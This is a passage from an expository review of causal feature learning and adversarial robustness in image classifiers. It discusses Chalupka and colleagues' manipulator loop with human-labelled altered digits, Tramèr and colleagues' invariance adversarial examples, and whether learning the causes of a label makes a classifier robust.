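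Chalupka tested the method on 100 simulated neurons. In half of them, a horizontal bar triggered a pulse of activity with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar triggered a rhythm of 30 cycles per second with the same probability. The other half did not respond to the images and produced a separate rhythm half the time. From 10,000 images and recordings, the method identified the bars as causes and the pulse and 30-cycle rhythm as effects. It excluded the unrelated rhythm, which might well have been included by an algorithm that searches only for conspicuous patterns.

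Another simulation tested whether the colour of a person's surroundings affects how well their skin conducts electricity, with latitude as a confounder. Chalupka took one hue from each of four observational classes, which were ranges of hues, and ran 25 trials with each. Conductance was above average in 22, 1, 6 and 23 of them. Merging the classes with similar results gave two causal classes, red hues and all others, which matched the simulation's true probabilities of above-average conductance, 0.83 for red hues and 0.1 for the rest. The counts of 1 and 6 differed even though their classes had the same true probability, so the experimenter has to decide how similar two estimates must be before merging their classes.

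### Adversarial examples in these terms

A classifier also responds to images, so its labels have a visual cause too. Only the pixels influence an ordinary classifier's label, so there is no confounding, and its causal classes are the regions of image space separated by its decision boundaries. People who label images divide the same space differently. An adversarial example is an altered image that stays in the same causal class as the original for people but gets a different label from the network. In the first version of their paper, Chalupka and colleagues discuss the adversarial digits that Szegedy and colleagues found, and aim to align the visual causes of the network's labels with those of human labels.

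This restatement has no perturbation budget, so it also covers stickers and stripes. A network can also make the opposite mistake. If a short stroke turns a 4 into a 9 and the network still classifies it as a 4, the visual cause has changed for people but not for the network.

A confounded training set is a different problem. Suppose annotators label photographs of animals, and each photograph has a caption saying where it was taken. When an animal is too blurred to recognise, they guess from the place, answering "cow" if it is a farm. The place also determines the background, so grass predicts the label "cow" even among equally blurred animals. Repainting the grass as sand would not change the caption, so the annotators would still answer "cow". The grass is therefore a spurious correlate in the formal sense, and the place is the confounder.

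In most image collections, by contrast, annotators see only the image, so the natural and the manipulated probabilities of a label are the same, the two partitions coincide, and S has only one value. Chalupka and colleagues therefore treat standard collections as already causal. They note that MNIST is a special case, because its creators asked students and government employees to write particular digits. If T were the requested digit, it would cause the image, which the theory rules out, so they define T as the answer a person gives after looking at the finished image.

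An ordinary labelled collection contains no spurious correlate under the formal definition, because the definition compares whole images. Annotators label a clear picture of a cow "cow" whether the cow stands on grass or on a beach, so both pictures belong to the same observational class. Yet networks trained on such a collection are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. A network learns from a limited number of pictures, and if nearly all the cows stand on grass, it can reduce its loss by detecting either the cow or the grass. The same is true of the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, which are faint patterns that occur in the same pictures as the ears and the fur. Grass and faint patterns are spurious correlates in the looser, more common sense: they help to predict a response, but altering them doesn't change it.

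The two problems need different remedies. Showing people the same photographs without the captions could repair the confounded labels. If the annotators saw only the images to begin with, relabeling would mostly produce the same labels, because the collection lacks images that separate the features, such as a cow on sand or a cat with the faint patterns of a dog. Chalupka and colleagues propose having people label altered images, which is one way to supply them.

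## Training on manipulated exemplars

Chalupka and colleagues call these altered images manipulated exemplars. A procedure they call the manipulator creates them by searching for small changes that switch the current network's output.

### The manipulator loop

The loop starts from a set of images with causal labels, which ordinary labelled collections already have. Each round then has five steps:

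1. Train a network C on all the labelled images collected so far.
2. Pick Q of these images at random, and for each one a target class ĉ that differs from its current label.
3. For each picked image i, search for the image j that minimises (1 − α) · |C(j) − ĉ| + α · d(i, j).
4. Show each resulting image j to the observer and record the observer's label, A(j).
5. Add these images and labels to the training set, and return to step 1.

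For a yes-or-no question such as "Is this a 7?", the target ĉ is 0 or 1 and the network's output C(j) lies between them. The first term penalises any output other than the target. The second penalises the distance d between the new image and the old one, and α sets the relative weight of the two terms. If α is 0.1, changing the output from 0 to the target of 1 reduces the first penalty by 0.9 and each unit of distance adds 0.1 to the second, so the search can move the image up to 9 units to make that change. If α is close to 1, leaving the image as it is gives the lowest total penalty.

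The sum has the same form as the one Szegedy and colleagues minimised, so the manipulator is in effect a targeted attack without a perturbation budget. Only the observer can tell whether its result is an adversarial example. If the network classifies the image as a 7 but the observer still sees a 4, the image is adversarial, and training the next network on it with the label 4 teaches that network that this change doesn't make a 7. If the observer also sees a 7, the image is a new 7 unusually close to a 4, and it helps locate where the class really changes.

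In the first version of the paper, Chalupka and colleagues relate the loop to two older methods for choosing which data to label. Uncertainty sampling selects the inputs a classifier is least certain about, which lie near its decision boundary. Density weighting gives more weight to inputs from regions with many real examples. The manipulator roughly does both, because it starts from real images and moves them no farther than necessary.

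The choice of distance affects how much the network learns. The published experiments use the L2 norm, while the first version's digit experiment uses the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. The first version also describes an extreme case, a distance that counts any two different images as equally far apart. The manipulator could then turn every image into the same stock 7, which would be a correct manipulation but would teach the network very little. Choosing the nearest image also serves the method's causal purpose. The manipulator doesn't check whether it has altered a spurious correlate along with the cause, so keeping the change small is a rule of thumb for leaving everything else alone.

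Two averages over the Q exemplars of a round track progress:

manipulation error = (1/Q) · Σ |A(j) − ĉ|,

manipulation distance = (1/Q) · Σ d(i, j).

With yes-or-no labels, the manipulation error is the share of exemplars that the observer does not assign to the target class. If a human observer rejects 26 of 200 exemplars, the error is 0.13.

### A toy case with two features

Suppose an image has only two properties, the strength of the stroke that makes a digit a 7 and the strength of a faint texture that people ignore. People see a 7 whenever the stroke is above zero. The training set contains a 7 at (1, 0.2) and its opposite, which is not a 7, at (−1, −0.2), so the texture predicts the label too. The network has learned

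score = stroke + 5 × texture

and answers "7" if the score is positive. It gives the two training images scores of 2 and −2, so it gets both right.

The distance from an image to the network's boundary is its score divided by the length of the weight vector. For the 7, that is 2/√(1² + 5²), or about 0.39. The human boundary is 1.00 away, since the stroke would have to fall from 1 to 0. The nearest point on the network's boundary is (0.923, −0.185). To get there, the manipulator barely changes the stroke but reverses the sign of the texture, so a person still sees a 7. A slightly longer step in the same direction gives an adversarial example. The observer labels the image at the boundary point "7" and its mirror image at (−0.923, 0.185) "not 7".

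The network now has to be refitted to four images. One way is the maximum-margin rule, which picks the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training image. This rule gives a score proportional to 5 × stroke − texture. The new boundary is 0.94 from the original 7, close to the human value of 1.00, and the network now depends mostly on the stroke.

The maximum-margin rule makes the exemplars look more effective than they are. Applied to the two original images alone, it gives 5 × stroke + texture, with a boundary 1.02 away, so in this case the rule produces the gain without any help from the observer. The exemplars themselves constrain the score much less. Any score of stroke + k × texture with k between −5 and 5 fits all four labels, and a network that settled at k = 4.9 would have its boundary only 0.40 from the 7. Chalupka and colleagues retrain without a maximum-margin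 rule, so the boundary may not move far beyond the new images.

Further rounds don't bring steady progress either. With maximum margin, the manipulator next moves the original 7 to (0.077, 0.385), which people would still call a 7, but only just. Refitting then brings the boundary back to 0.72, and a third round moves it out to 0.94 again.

### Why images need many more exemplars

The toy case has one misleading direction, but an MNIST digit has 784 pixel values, so even if a single direction decided what people see, 783 others would remain. Each exemplar moves an image in one direction, so a hundred exemplars can cover at most a hundred directions. In the hundreds that remain, the network can use any pattern that helps predict the label without contradicting any of the observer's answers. Retraining may therefore replace one fragile texture with another. The problem is larger for an ImageNet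 picture, which has about 190 times as many directions.

One exemplar per direction might be enough for a linear network, because it applies the same weights to every image. In a deep network, a texture may have no effect on the output near one image of a 7 but affect it near another, so the exemplars must cover many directions around many kinds of image. In practice, networks respond similarly to similar images, so what a network learns from exemplars of one digit image carries over to others, but nobody can predict how far.

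Learning theory has a formal counterpart to asking the observer. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) describes a model by Awasthi and colleagues in which a learner can make local membership queries, which request the label of any point close to a training example. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives a lower bound on how many such queries a learner needs. The inputs are strings of bits, all equally likely, and the rule to learn is a conjunction, such as "bits 3, 8 and 20 are all on". If an attacker can flip ρ bits, the number of queries needed grows at least in proportion to 2^ρ, so allowing 20 flips instead of 10 multiplies this minimum by about a thousand. Digits and photographs are distributed very differently from these strings, so the bound can't be used to estimate how many exemplars an image classifier needs. But it does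 show that learning even a simple rule robustly can require a very large number of labels near the training data.

*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* also considers a more powerful query, which checks whether the learner's current rule is correct throughout a region and returns a counterexample if it isn't. When the region is as large as the attacker's budget, the query tests whether the learner is robust there. A person can't answer such a query, because people judge images one at a time.

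### The bar experiment

Chalupka and colleagues first tried the loop on their bar images, each of which had at most one bar of each kind and random noise in about 3% of its pixels. The network had one hidden layer of 100 units. The simulation that generated the images also supplied the responses. Before the first round, they ran one experiment per observational class to replace the natural response probabilities with causal ones.

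In the first round, almost 40% of the manipulations failed because they changed the network's output without adding or removing a horizontal bar. The failure rate fell to about 10% after ten rounds and about 6% after twenty. The average distance hardly changed, but the later manipulations preserved irrelevant pixels much better.

Chalupka and colleagues stress that the trained manipulator ignores the vertical bar, even though the bar correlates strongly with the response. The relabelling before the first round probably explains this. The two coins are independent, so once the labels depend only on the horizontal bar, the vertical bar doesn't predict them. Even with these causally correct labels, the network still changed its answer in response to pixel changes that neither added nor removed a horizontal bar. The loop repaired this fault, which is much closer to adversarial examples than to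 confounding.

### The first digit experiment

In the December 2014 version of their paper, Chalupka and colleagues trained another network, with 100 hidden units, to classify MNIST digits as 7 or not 7. A person judged 200 manipulated digits in each of 20 rounds, 4,000 in all. The digits covered about one degree of the visual field, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.

At the start, about 90% of the manipulations failed. For example, a 3 still looked like the same 3 after the network began classifying it as a 7, the effect Szegedy and colleagues had reported. After 20 rounds, the failure rate had fallen to 13% according to the caption of the sample images, or "about 10%" according to the main text. The manipulator had learned to add a bar to the top of a 1 and to remove part of a 0. The remaining failures looked like very noisy attempts at a 7, and Chalupka and colleagues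 report that none of the altered digits still looked like the original.

To make an image no longer show a 7, the manipulator sometimes closed the digit's loop to make a 9, but in less impressive cases it just added noise until the digit was hard to read. Both count as correct, since the only criterion was whether the image showed a 7.

The exemplars did not affect the network's accuracy on ordinary test digits, where its error stayed at about 4% throughout. That is a high error rate for MNIST, and Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that their network was far from the state of the art.

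### The published digit experiment

The published version replaces this experiment with a larger one that covers all ten digits. Chalupka and colleagues trained ten networks, each to distinguish one target digit from the other nine. For each network, they used 2,500 images of the target digit and 2,500 of other digits for training, and another 1,250 images to choose among four network sizes. They then used each network to alter 1,000 of its training images, turning the target digit into something else and other digits into the target.

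This produced 10,000 exemplars per round. Chalupka and colleagues shuffled them and showed each one to five people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The annotators typed the digit they saw, or a question mark if they couldn't recognise one, and the majority decided whether the image showed the target digit. Each round used 200 annotators, who judged 250 images each. The graph in Chalupka's thesis covers about five rounds.

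The manipulation error fell from round to round while the distance grew, but the text gives no final error. In the sample images, early manipulators scatter small changes over the digit, while later ones replace its strokes with those of the target digit, as a successful manipulation must.

### What a falling manipulation error shows

The drop from about 90% to 13% is evidence that the labels changed what the network responds to. At first, the search could nearly always find a change that affected the network but not the person. By the end, it usually had to redraw the digit. The growing distance in both digit experiments also suggests that the decision boundary moved away from the training images.

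Neither version reports robust accuracy. The manipulation error depends only on the one image that a single search returned. If retraining had masked the network's gradients, the search could miss an adversarial example close by and find a recognisable 7 farther away. The error would fall and the distance would grow, although the network would be as easy to fool as before. Only a stronger attack could rule this out. The multi-step attacks that are now standard came later, but the one-step method was already available, since the published version cites Goodfellow and colleagues' paper on it.

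The starting images also came from the training set, so the results don't show whether the networks resist manipulation of digits they have never seen. There was no control network trained on the same exemplars without the observers' labels, which would have helped separate the effect of the labels from the effect of seeing thousands of extra images. Nobody tried the loop on natural photographs, where the background, lighting and texture leave much more room for misleading patterns than a white digit on black does.

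Even a perfect network could have a manipulation error above zero. If its boundary matched the human one exactly and the search stopped there, people would disagree about the exemplars, and many would count as failures. The final 13% may therefore include some images on which the network was no more wrong than the observer.

Chalupka and colleagues make no strong claims on this point. In the published version, they write that one could view the loop as an attempt to train a classifier that resists adversarial examples, and that the loop improves the boundaries of an ordinary classifier. They add that the loop's ultimate purpose is to extract causal features and manipulate them automatically. In the first version, they wrote even more cautiously that such training "may help" machines cope with image variations they have not seen before.

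### Asking for the label or assuming it

Adversarial training limits the change to ε and keeps the original label, while the loop doesn't limit the change and asks an observer for the label. For a yes-or-no question, both methods give a failed manipulation the same label, because the observer still sees the original class. This was true of about 180 of the 200 exemplars in the first round on the digit 7, so adversarial training would have labelled those correctly without an observer. The observer adds information only when the manipulation has changed the class, which happens more often as training succeeds.

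Human labels are also slow to collect, while adversarial training needs new perturbations at every step. Having five people label one altered copy of each MNIST training image would take 300,000 judgements, and training usually passes through the data many times. Human observers can give the network a few thousand correct labels for large changes, while adversarial training provides millions of labels for small changes, nearly all of them correct if ε is small enough.

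Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested what happens when ε is too large. They looked for perturbations of size at most ε that change the label people give an image but not the network's prediction. They call the results invariance adversarial examples, although these fall outside the usual definition of an adversarial example.

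To alter a test digit, the researchers took digits of other classes from the data set, rotated and shifted them slightly, and picked the one nearest to the original. They then moved the original towards it as far as the perturbation limit allowed. One researcher also edited 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then judged 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new label.

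At ε = 0.3, the usual budget for MNIST, the automatic method changed the label of 21% of the digits and hand editing changed 26%. At ε = 0.4, they changed 37% and 88%. When the attack could change a few pixels by any amount, it succeeded on 55% of the digits, changing an average of 26 pixels out of 784. None of the unaltered digits changed its label. A network that keeps its original answer everywhere within ε = 0.3 must therefore misclassify some of those images.

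Tramèr and colleagues then compared the networks' predictions with the new human labels. One of the defences, ABS (analysis by synthesis), learns a separate model of what each digit looks like and picks the digit whose model best fits the image.

| Digits whose human label had changed | Ordinary network agrees with people | Network with adversarial training at L∞ 0.3 | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ change of up to 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 14% |
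| L∞ change of up to 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 18% |
| A few pixels changed by any amount | 80% | 56% | 58% |

The first row is based on few images, because most attempts at that budget failed. It is also the only row within the budget that the adversarially trained network was built to handle. But every defended network did worse than the ordinary one. In a series of networks trained with budgets from 0 to 0.4, those trained with larger budgets agreed less with people. Even training at budgets below 0.1, which are too small to change most digits, made this kind of error more common.

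Even a sound proof of robustness doesn't help with these errors, because it can guarantee that a network's label stays the same in places where the correct label changes. One network had a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4, based on the original test labels. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

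To solve the problem, a distance would have to place every image closer to images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues show that finding such a distance is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could classify an image perfectly by giving it the label of its nearest neighbour. This is a good argument for asking people instead. The manipulator also uses a crude distance, but only to choose questions for the observer, so a bad distance wastes some of the observer's time without producing wrong labels.

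The loop isn't well suited to finding these errors, though, because its search ends where the network's answer changes, and the problem with label-changing perturbations is that the answer stays the same. If a network went on answering "4" until the altered digit was an unmistakable 7, the manipulation would count as a success. Manipulating real 7s towards 4 might reveal the misplaced boundary from the other side, but only if the search happened to reach it. A low manipulation error combined with a large distance may therefore mean that the network has become too insensitive. Hand editing had a much higher success rate at 0.4, which suggests that people would need to help make the images as well as label them.

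MNIST may exaggerate the problem, because its budgets are so large. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only vision task on which networks resisted large perturbations, and they expect the same trade-off elsewhere once networks become robust enough. They cite studies in which an L∞ change of 25/255, about three times the usual budget, reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and a change of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. But Bartoldson and colleagues found that some labels already change at 8/255. They also point to earlier experiments in which images made to fool ordinary networks misled people only when they had very little time to look. Images made to fool robust networks can mislead people even with unlimited time. As networks improve, it therefore becomes less safe to assume that the label stays the same, and human labels become more useful.

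### Later work with human labels

Other researchers have since collected human judgements on images generated using networks, mostly to compare networks with people. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) started from random noise and altered it until two networks classified it differently, for example as a 3 and a 7. At least one of the networks must then be wrong, whatever the image shows, so the method doesn't have to assume that altering an image preserves its label.

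For MNIST, they compared nine networks. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 disputed images and 100 ordinary ones. ABS predicted these ratings best, and most networks trained only to assign labels did much worse. For CIFAR-10, they compared seven networks using the ratings of 60 people. A hybrid network that learns both to classify images and to estimate how probable an image is predicted the ratings best, followed by two adversarially trained networks. On the disputed images alone, these three did not differ significantly. In both experiments, the average rating of the other participants predicted a person's ratings better than any network did.

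ABS was less human-like than an ordinary network on Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits, so its ranking depends on how the test images are made. Images made from noise favour a network that has learned what digits look like, but a network that is too stable does badly on real digits with small changes. A defence trained on human labels would need to be tested on both kinds of image.

Golan and colleagues trained one of their networks on MNIST and a varied set of pictures without digits, yet it still detected digits in images that people found meaningless. Unlike manipulated exemplars, the extra pictures had not been chosen to fool the network, so the result counts against the general idea of fixing a classifier with more labelled images, but not against the loop itself.

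Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did the closest later work to the loop in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They steered a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps, towards digits that two classifiers labelled differently or that one classifier scored about equally for two classes. The diffusion model keeps the images looking like handwriting, which avoids much of the meaningless noise in earlier images of this kind. They recruited 400 people to say which digit they saw and excluded 154 who failed check questions. The remaining 246 gave 116,715 answers on 19,943 images.

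Wei and colleagues then retrained several classifiers on an equal mixture of these images and ordinary MNIST digits. On generated images held out from training, the networks predicted people's answers about 20% better than before, with almost no change on MNIST overall. They also became better at identifying ambiguous images. For one network, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and people's disagreement rose from 0.08 to 0.74. This fills one of the gaps in Chalupka and colleagues' experiments by showing that human labels on images near the boundary can improve a network's answers on similar images it has not seen. But the held-out images had been generated against the networks before retraining, so the result doesn't show how many new errors an attacker could find afterwards.

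A smaller experiment did generate new images after retraining. Wei and colleagues adapted networks to 18 individual participants and used them to make images that two particular people should read as two different, specified digits. The share of images that the two people read as the intended digits, in either order, rose by only 3%. Among those images, the share in which each person gave the answer intended for them rose by 12%. These tests measure how well the networks predict and influence people, not robust accuracy.

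## Does learning causes make a classifier robust?

Collecting human labels for altered images is one way to act on a more general argument, that a classifier which has learned what causes a label should resist adversarial examples. Chalupka and colleagues only hint at this argument, but many later defences depend on it. It has four premises:

1. Ordinary classifiers use features that help predict a label but don't cause people to give it.
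2. Small perturbations fool classifiers by changing those features.
3. Causally motivated training, meaning any method justified by a claim about which features cause the label, stops a classifier from relying on them.
4. A classifier that relied only on causes would change its answer only when people would change theirs.

If all four were true, causally motivated training would prevent adversarial examples. Each is true in some cases, but the argument holds only if all four are true of the same features and classifiers.

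### Confounding or missing coverage

The wrong-label experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is strong evidence that classifiers use predictive patterns that people ignore, but it doesn't explain why. Many causal accounts attribute this to a confounder. Chalupka and colleagues, however, regard standard image collections as already causal, because annotators respond only to the image. On that view, the problem must be that the collection lacks certain images.

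A single feature of an image can be confounded with the label even when the whole image is not. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, use a test collection called Waterbirds, made of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the kind of bird. If half the birds are waterbirds, an image with a water background has a 0.95 probability of being labelled "waterbird". If someone pasted water behind a randomly chosen bird, the probability would be 0.5. The background and the label are therefore confounded, and in real photographs the common cause would be the place where the photograph was taken. The whole image and the label are not confounded, because people see the same bird whatever is behind it.

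For backgrounds, the two diagnoses lead to much the same remedy. The other 5% of the training images show a bird in the wrong setting, and a trainer can weight each of them 19 times as heavily so that the background no longer predicts the label. Adjusting for a confounder always requires such exceptions.

A training set may contain no exceptions to a combination of faint patterns. Suppose an image contains 3,000 independent patterns, each of which points to the correct one of two classes in 55% of images. Each pattern has many exceptions, but a classifier that follows the majority errs only about once in 50 million images. A training set of 50,000 images therefore almost certainly contains no exceptions that training could weight more heavily. An attacker can create an exception by reversing about 150 of the patterns. In this case, it is more useful to treat the problem as a lack of coverage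 in the training data, because only new images can separate the combined pattern from the class.

One could test the diagnoses by removing the confounding and then attacking the network. The bar experiment came close to this. Its network learned from causal labels, and many manipulations still changed its output without changing the cause, so confounding can't explain those failures.

The diagnosis also affects which new images to collect. Researchers who suspect a confounder, such as the background, will collect images that vary it. If they suspect missing coverage instead, they have to vary whatever features the network responds to, and nobody can list those in advance.

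### Patterns that people can't see

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner questions whether a classifier should ignore such patterns. Some of them may be real properties of the object that human eyes miss. Many birds, for instance, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Buckner also speculates that networks predict how proteins fold from patterns that span the whole molecule and are too complex for any biologist to take in.

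Other patterns may be artifacts, which are by-products of the method of observation but can still be good predictors. For example, a lens flare in a photograph indicates where the light came from, although there was no flare in the scene. To identify artifacts, Buckner suggests checking whether different learning methods find the same pattern, and whether altering it changes anything else. Sunlight flickering through one German forest used to give Buckner a visual migraine, so the migraine predicted the forest perfectly, but treating it would not have changed the forest.

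So a feature that people don't use in their judgement may still be closely related to the object. This hardly matters for handwritten digits, where human readers decide the correct answer, but it would matter for photographs of moles if the correct answer came from a biopsy. A pattern that dermatologists overlook might be a sign of cancer, and training on their labels could teach a network to ignore it.

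However, whether a pattern is real makes little difference to how well a network resists attacks. An attacker edits the photograph rather than the mole, and can reverse a faint pattern in the pixels either way. A network that stops using a real but fragile pattern becomes harder to fool but less accurate on unaltered photographs.

### Spurious features that small perturbations can't change

Nakkiran's adversarial examples carry no useful feature, which shows that small perturbations don't always work by changing predictive patterns. Many spurious features are also too large for a small perturbation to change. Turning grass into sand, for example, alters the pixels by far more than 8/255.

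Moayeri and colleagues constructed a dataset in which a spurious feature helped networks resist attacks. They tinted CIFAR-10 images by adding 0.25 to every value in one colour channel, usually red for the first five classes and green for the other five. They varied how often the tint matched the class and trained networks without any defence. Networks trained with a more reliable tint were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images had the same kind of tint. The gain in accuracy under attack was up to four times the gain on unattacked images.

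The likely reason is that the tint is large. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can undo only about an eighth of it, so the tint still indicates the right half of the classes. Moayeri and colleagues call the example contrived and allow that other spurious features may well cause vulnerability. But when they repeated the test with backgrounds, on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, informative backgrounds again raised accuracy, nearly always by more under attack than without one.

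A feature can be spurious, fragile, or both, and the argument that learning causes makes a classifier robust applies only to features that are both. A network could stop using backgrounds and still be just as easy to fool with faint patterns.

### Adversarial training and backgrounds

If spurious features were what made classifiers vulnerable, one would expect a network trained to resist attacks to rely on them less. Moayeri and colleagues found that it often relies on them more. They first derived this for a linear model that predicts a number from two groups of features. The core features determine the number, and the spurious ones merely correlate with the core features. If θ is the list of the model's weights, the average loss under the worst attack is

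L(θ) = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)².

Here σ is the typical size of the model's errors without an attack, c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36. The product ε‖θ‖_q is the furthest an attacker can move the prediction. The value of q depends on the attacker's norm p through 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ‖θ‖_q is the L2 norm of the weights for an L2 attack and the sum of their absolute values for an L∞ attack.

Suppose a spurious feature nearly duplicates a core feature. A model could put a weight of 1 on the core feature alone, or 0.5 on each, and its predictions would be almost the same. The L2 norm of the weights is 1 in the first case and about 0.71 in the second. Using both features reduces the damage from an L2 attack by 29%, because the attacker has to divide the perturbation between them.

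Under an L∞ attack, the absolute weights add up to 1 whether or not the model uses the spurious feature, so using it doesn't make the model more robust. But if the spurious feature's values are three times as large as the core feature's, a weight of one third is enough. The attacker can then change the output by only a third as much, so the spurious feature is safer to use than the core one.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten trained against L2 attacks and ten against L∞ attacks. In one test, each object appeared on a background from another photograph, which showed either the same class or a random one. An ordinary ResNet-50 had 9.7% lower accuracy with random backgrounds than with same-class ones, while the drop was 18.9% for a ResNet-50 trained against L2 attacks with a budget of 5. Measured in percentage points, nine of the ten L2-trained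 networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary networks, but only five of the ten L∞-trained ones did. On Waterbirds, all the L2-trained networks and six of the ten L∞-trained ones had a larger accuracy gap between birds in their usual setting and birds in the wrong one.

The networks also did worse on ObjectNet, a collection of photos of household objects taken from odd angles and against varied backgrounds. Their accuracy fell by more than expected from their lower accuracy on ImageNet. Noise and blur, which degrade the object and its surroundings alike, caused no such extra loss.

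The evidence is much stronger for L2 training than for L∞ training, which is the more common defence. Some larger networks trained against L∞ attacks relied on backgrounds less than ordinary ones did, and Moayeri and colleagues say that their theory doesn't explain this. The ResNet-50 with the 18.9% drop is also much less accurate than the undefended one, classifying 56.1% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly compared with 75.8%. A network that can no longer use fine detail may have to depend more on backgrounds.

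Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, looked for conditions under which L∞ perturbations help. They trained a linear classifier on artificial data with one core and one spurious feature, perturbed the data once to fool it, and trained a second classifier on the result. They then compared the two classifiers on data where the spurious feature no longer predicted the label. L∞ perturbations improved accuracy when the spurious correlation was moderate, or when it was strong but the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious one. When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature separated the classes more clearly, perturbations under either norm could reduce accuracy.

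Standard adversarial training gave similar results on the same data. Wang and colleagues did not test photographs, because nobody has a good way to measure how separable a feature is in them. Their result could explain why L∞ training had mixed effects on ImageNet, but for real images this remains a hypothesis. Either way, we can't tell from a network's robust accuracy whether it has learned the causes of the label.

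### What causal labels leave open

The Causal Coarsening Theorem lets a few experiments provide causal labels for a whole collection of images, but only for images that occur naturally. This limits its use for removing a classifier's reliance on spurious features. At a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which allows up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions of a single picture, practically none of which will ever occur unless somebody makes them.

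The theorem doesn't help with adversarial examples, even if it applies to them because camera noise gives every possible image some tiny probability. Each adversarial example would then belong to an observational class and, with rare exceptions, have the same effect as the rest of that class. But finding its class would require knowing how people respond when the image occurs naturally, and nobody will ever see it occur. The manipulator loop relies instead on showing the altered image to a person and recording the response.

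Causal labels also don't determine how a network classifies images that fall between its training examples. Chalupka and colleagues train an ordinary neural network on such labels, and this training rewards correct answers only on the images it is given. They regard successful manipulations as strong evidence that the network has found the visual cause, but a different search might still find a change that fools only the network.

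### Does the image cause the label?

Chalupka and colleagues assume that the image causes the label. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues point out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) that the same digits and labels could arise in three ways. If someone tells a writer which digits to write, the label causes the image. If the writer chooses the digits and also records the labels, the writer's choice causes both the image and the label. If a person looks at finished digits and names them, the image causes the label.

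In the last case, a classifier tries to learn the causal mechanism, which is the process an observer uses to label images. Schölkopf and colleagues expect adversarial examples to be harder to find for such a classifier, because a causal mechanism stays the same when its inputs change. For example, a person uses the same process to name a digit whether or not somebody has altered it.

Experimental results don't fit this expectation very well. Annotators labelled most photograph collections by looking at the pictures, yet ordinary networks trained on these collections can drop to zero accuracy under attack. The labelling mechanism may stay the same for all images, but the network has learned it only for images like those in its training set. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that attacks may still exploit errors in the network's approximation of the mechanism.

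In *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf take the opposite view of the causal direction. They argue that a handwritten 7 is caused by the writer's intention to write a 7, so a classifier has to infer the cause from its effect. They expect adversarial examples in such tasks because a well-behaved process can have a badly behaved inverse, in which case a tiny change in the effect may lead to a completely different conclusion about its cause.

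Kilbertus and colleagues propose running the causal process forwards, from object to picture. To classify a picture of a cat, a program would take objects from a large library, render each one realistically from every angle, and compare the renderings with the picture. If one matches, the program returns the name of the object. If none match, it gives no answer. Kilbertus and colleagues state that this procedure can't be fooled if the causal model is known and deterministic and the number of possible causes is finite.

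An adversarial photograph will rarely match any rendering exactly, so the program would usually refuse to classify it. It would make no mistakes, but its robust accuracy could be close to zero. To accept near matches, the program would need a measure of distance between images, and Tramèr and colleagues showed that finding one that always places an image closest to its own class is as hard as finding a perfect classifier. In practice, the forward model also has to be learned, and attackers can exploit its errors. Schölkopf and colleagues cite analysis by synthesis as evidence for this approach, but on the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered, an analysis-by-synthesis classifier agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

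The two accounts describe different steps in the same causal process. The writer's intention causes the image, and the image causes the reader's label. The intended digit and the reader's label differ when somebody closes the top of a written 4 so that a reader sees a 9. The definition of an adversarial example depends on what people see, so the relevant label here is the reader's, and the image is its cause.

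### A causal feature computed in a fragile way

By definition, a classifier that computed the visual cause of people's answers exactly would change its output only when people changed their answers. A trained network only approximates the cause, and it can match the cause on every natural image and still be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

Suppose a network detects a certain stroke in a digit by measuring how dark the stroke is, from 0 to 1, and answers yes if the score is above 0.5. Suppose also that 60 pixels along the edge of the image are blank in every training picture, and that each still has a weight of 0.1 from random initialization. Blank pixels have the value 0 and add nothing to the score, so training on these images doesn't correct their weights. An attacker who raises all 60 pixels by 0.1, well within the usual limit for MNIST attacks, adds 0.6 to the score. The network then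 detects a stroke that isn't there, although people still see the same digit with a slightly grey edge.

The edge pixels never vary in the training data, so they aren't spuriously correlated with anything. Neither removing every confounder nor relabelling every training image would fix the fault. A defender of the argument could reply that this network doesn't rely only on causes, since changing the edge pixels changes its output. That reply saves the fourth premise, but the argument then depends entirely on the third, which would require causally motivated training to remove every dependence that could affect the output, including those that no natural image reveals.

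In this small example, weight decay would shrink the leftover weights. In a deep network, nobody can list the corresponding faults, but adversarial training searches for them directly, within the perturbation limit set for training.

### Perturbations that affect people and neurons

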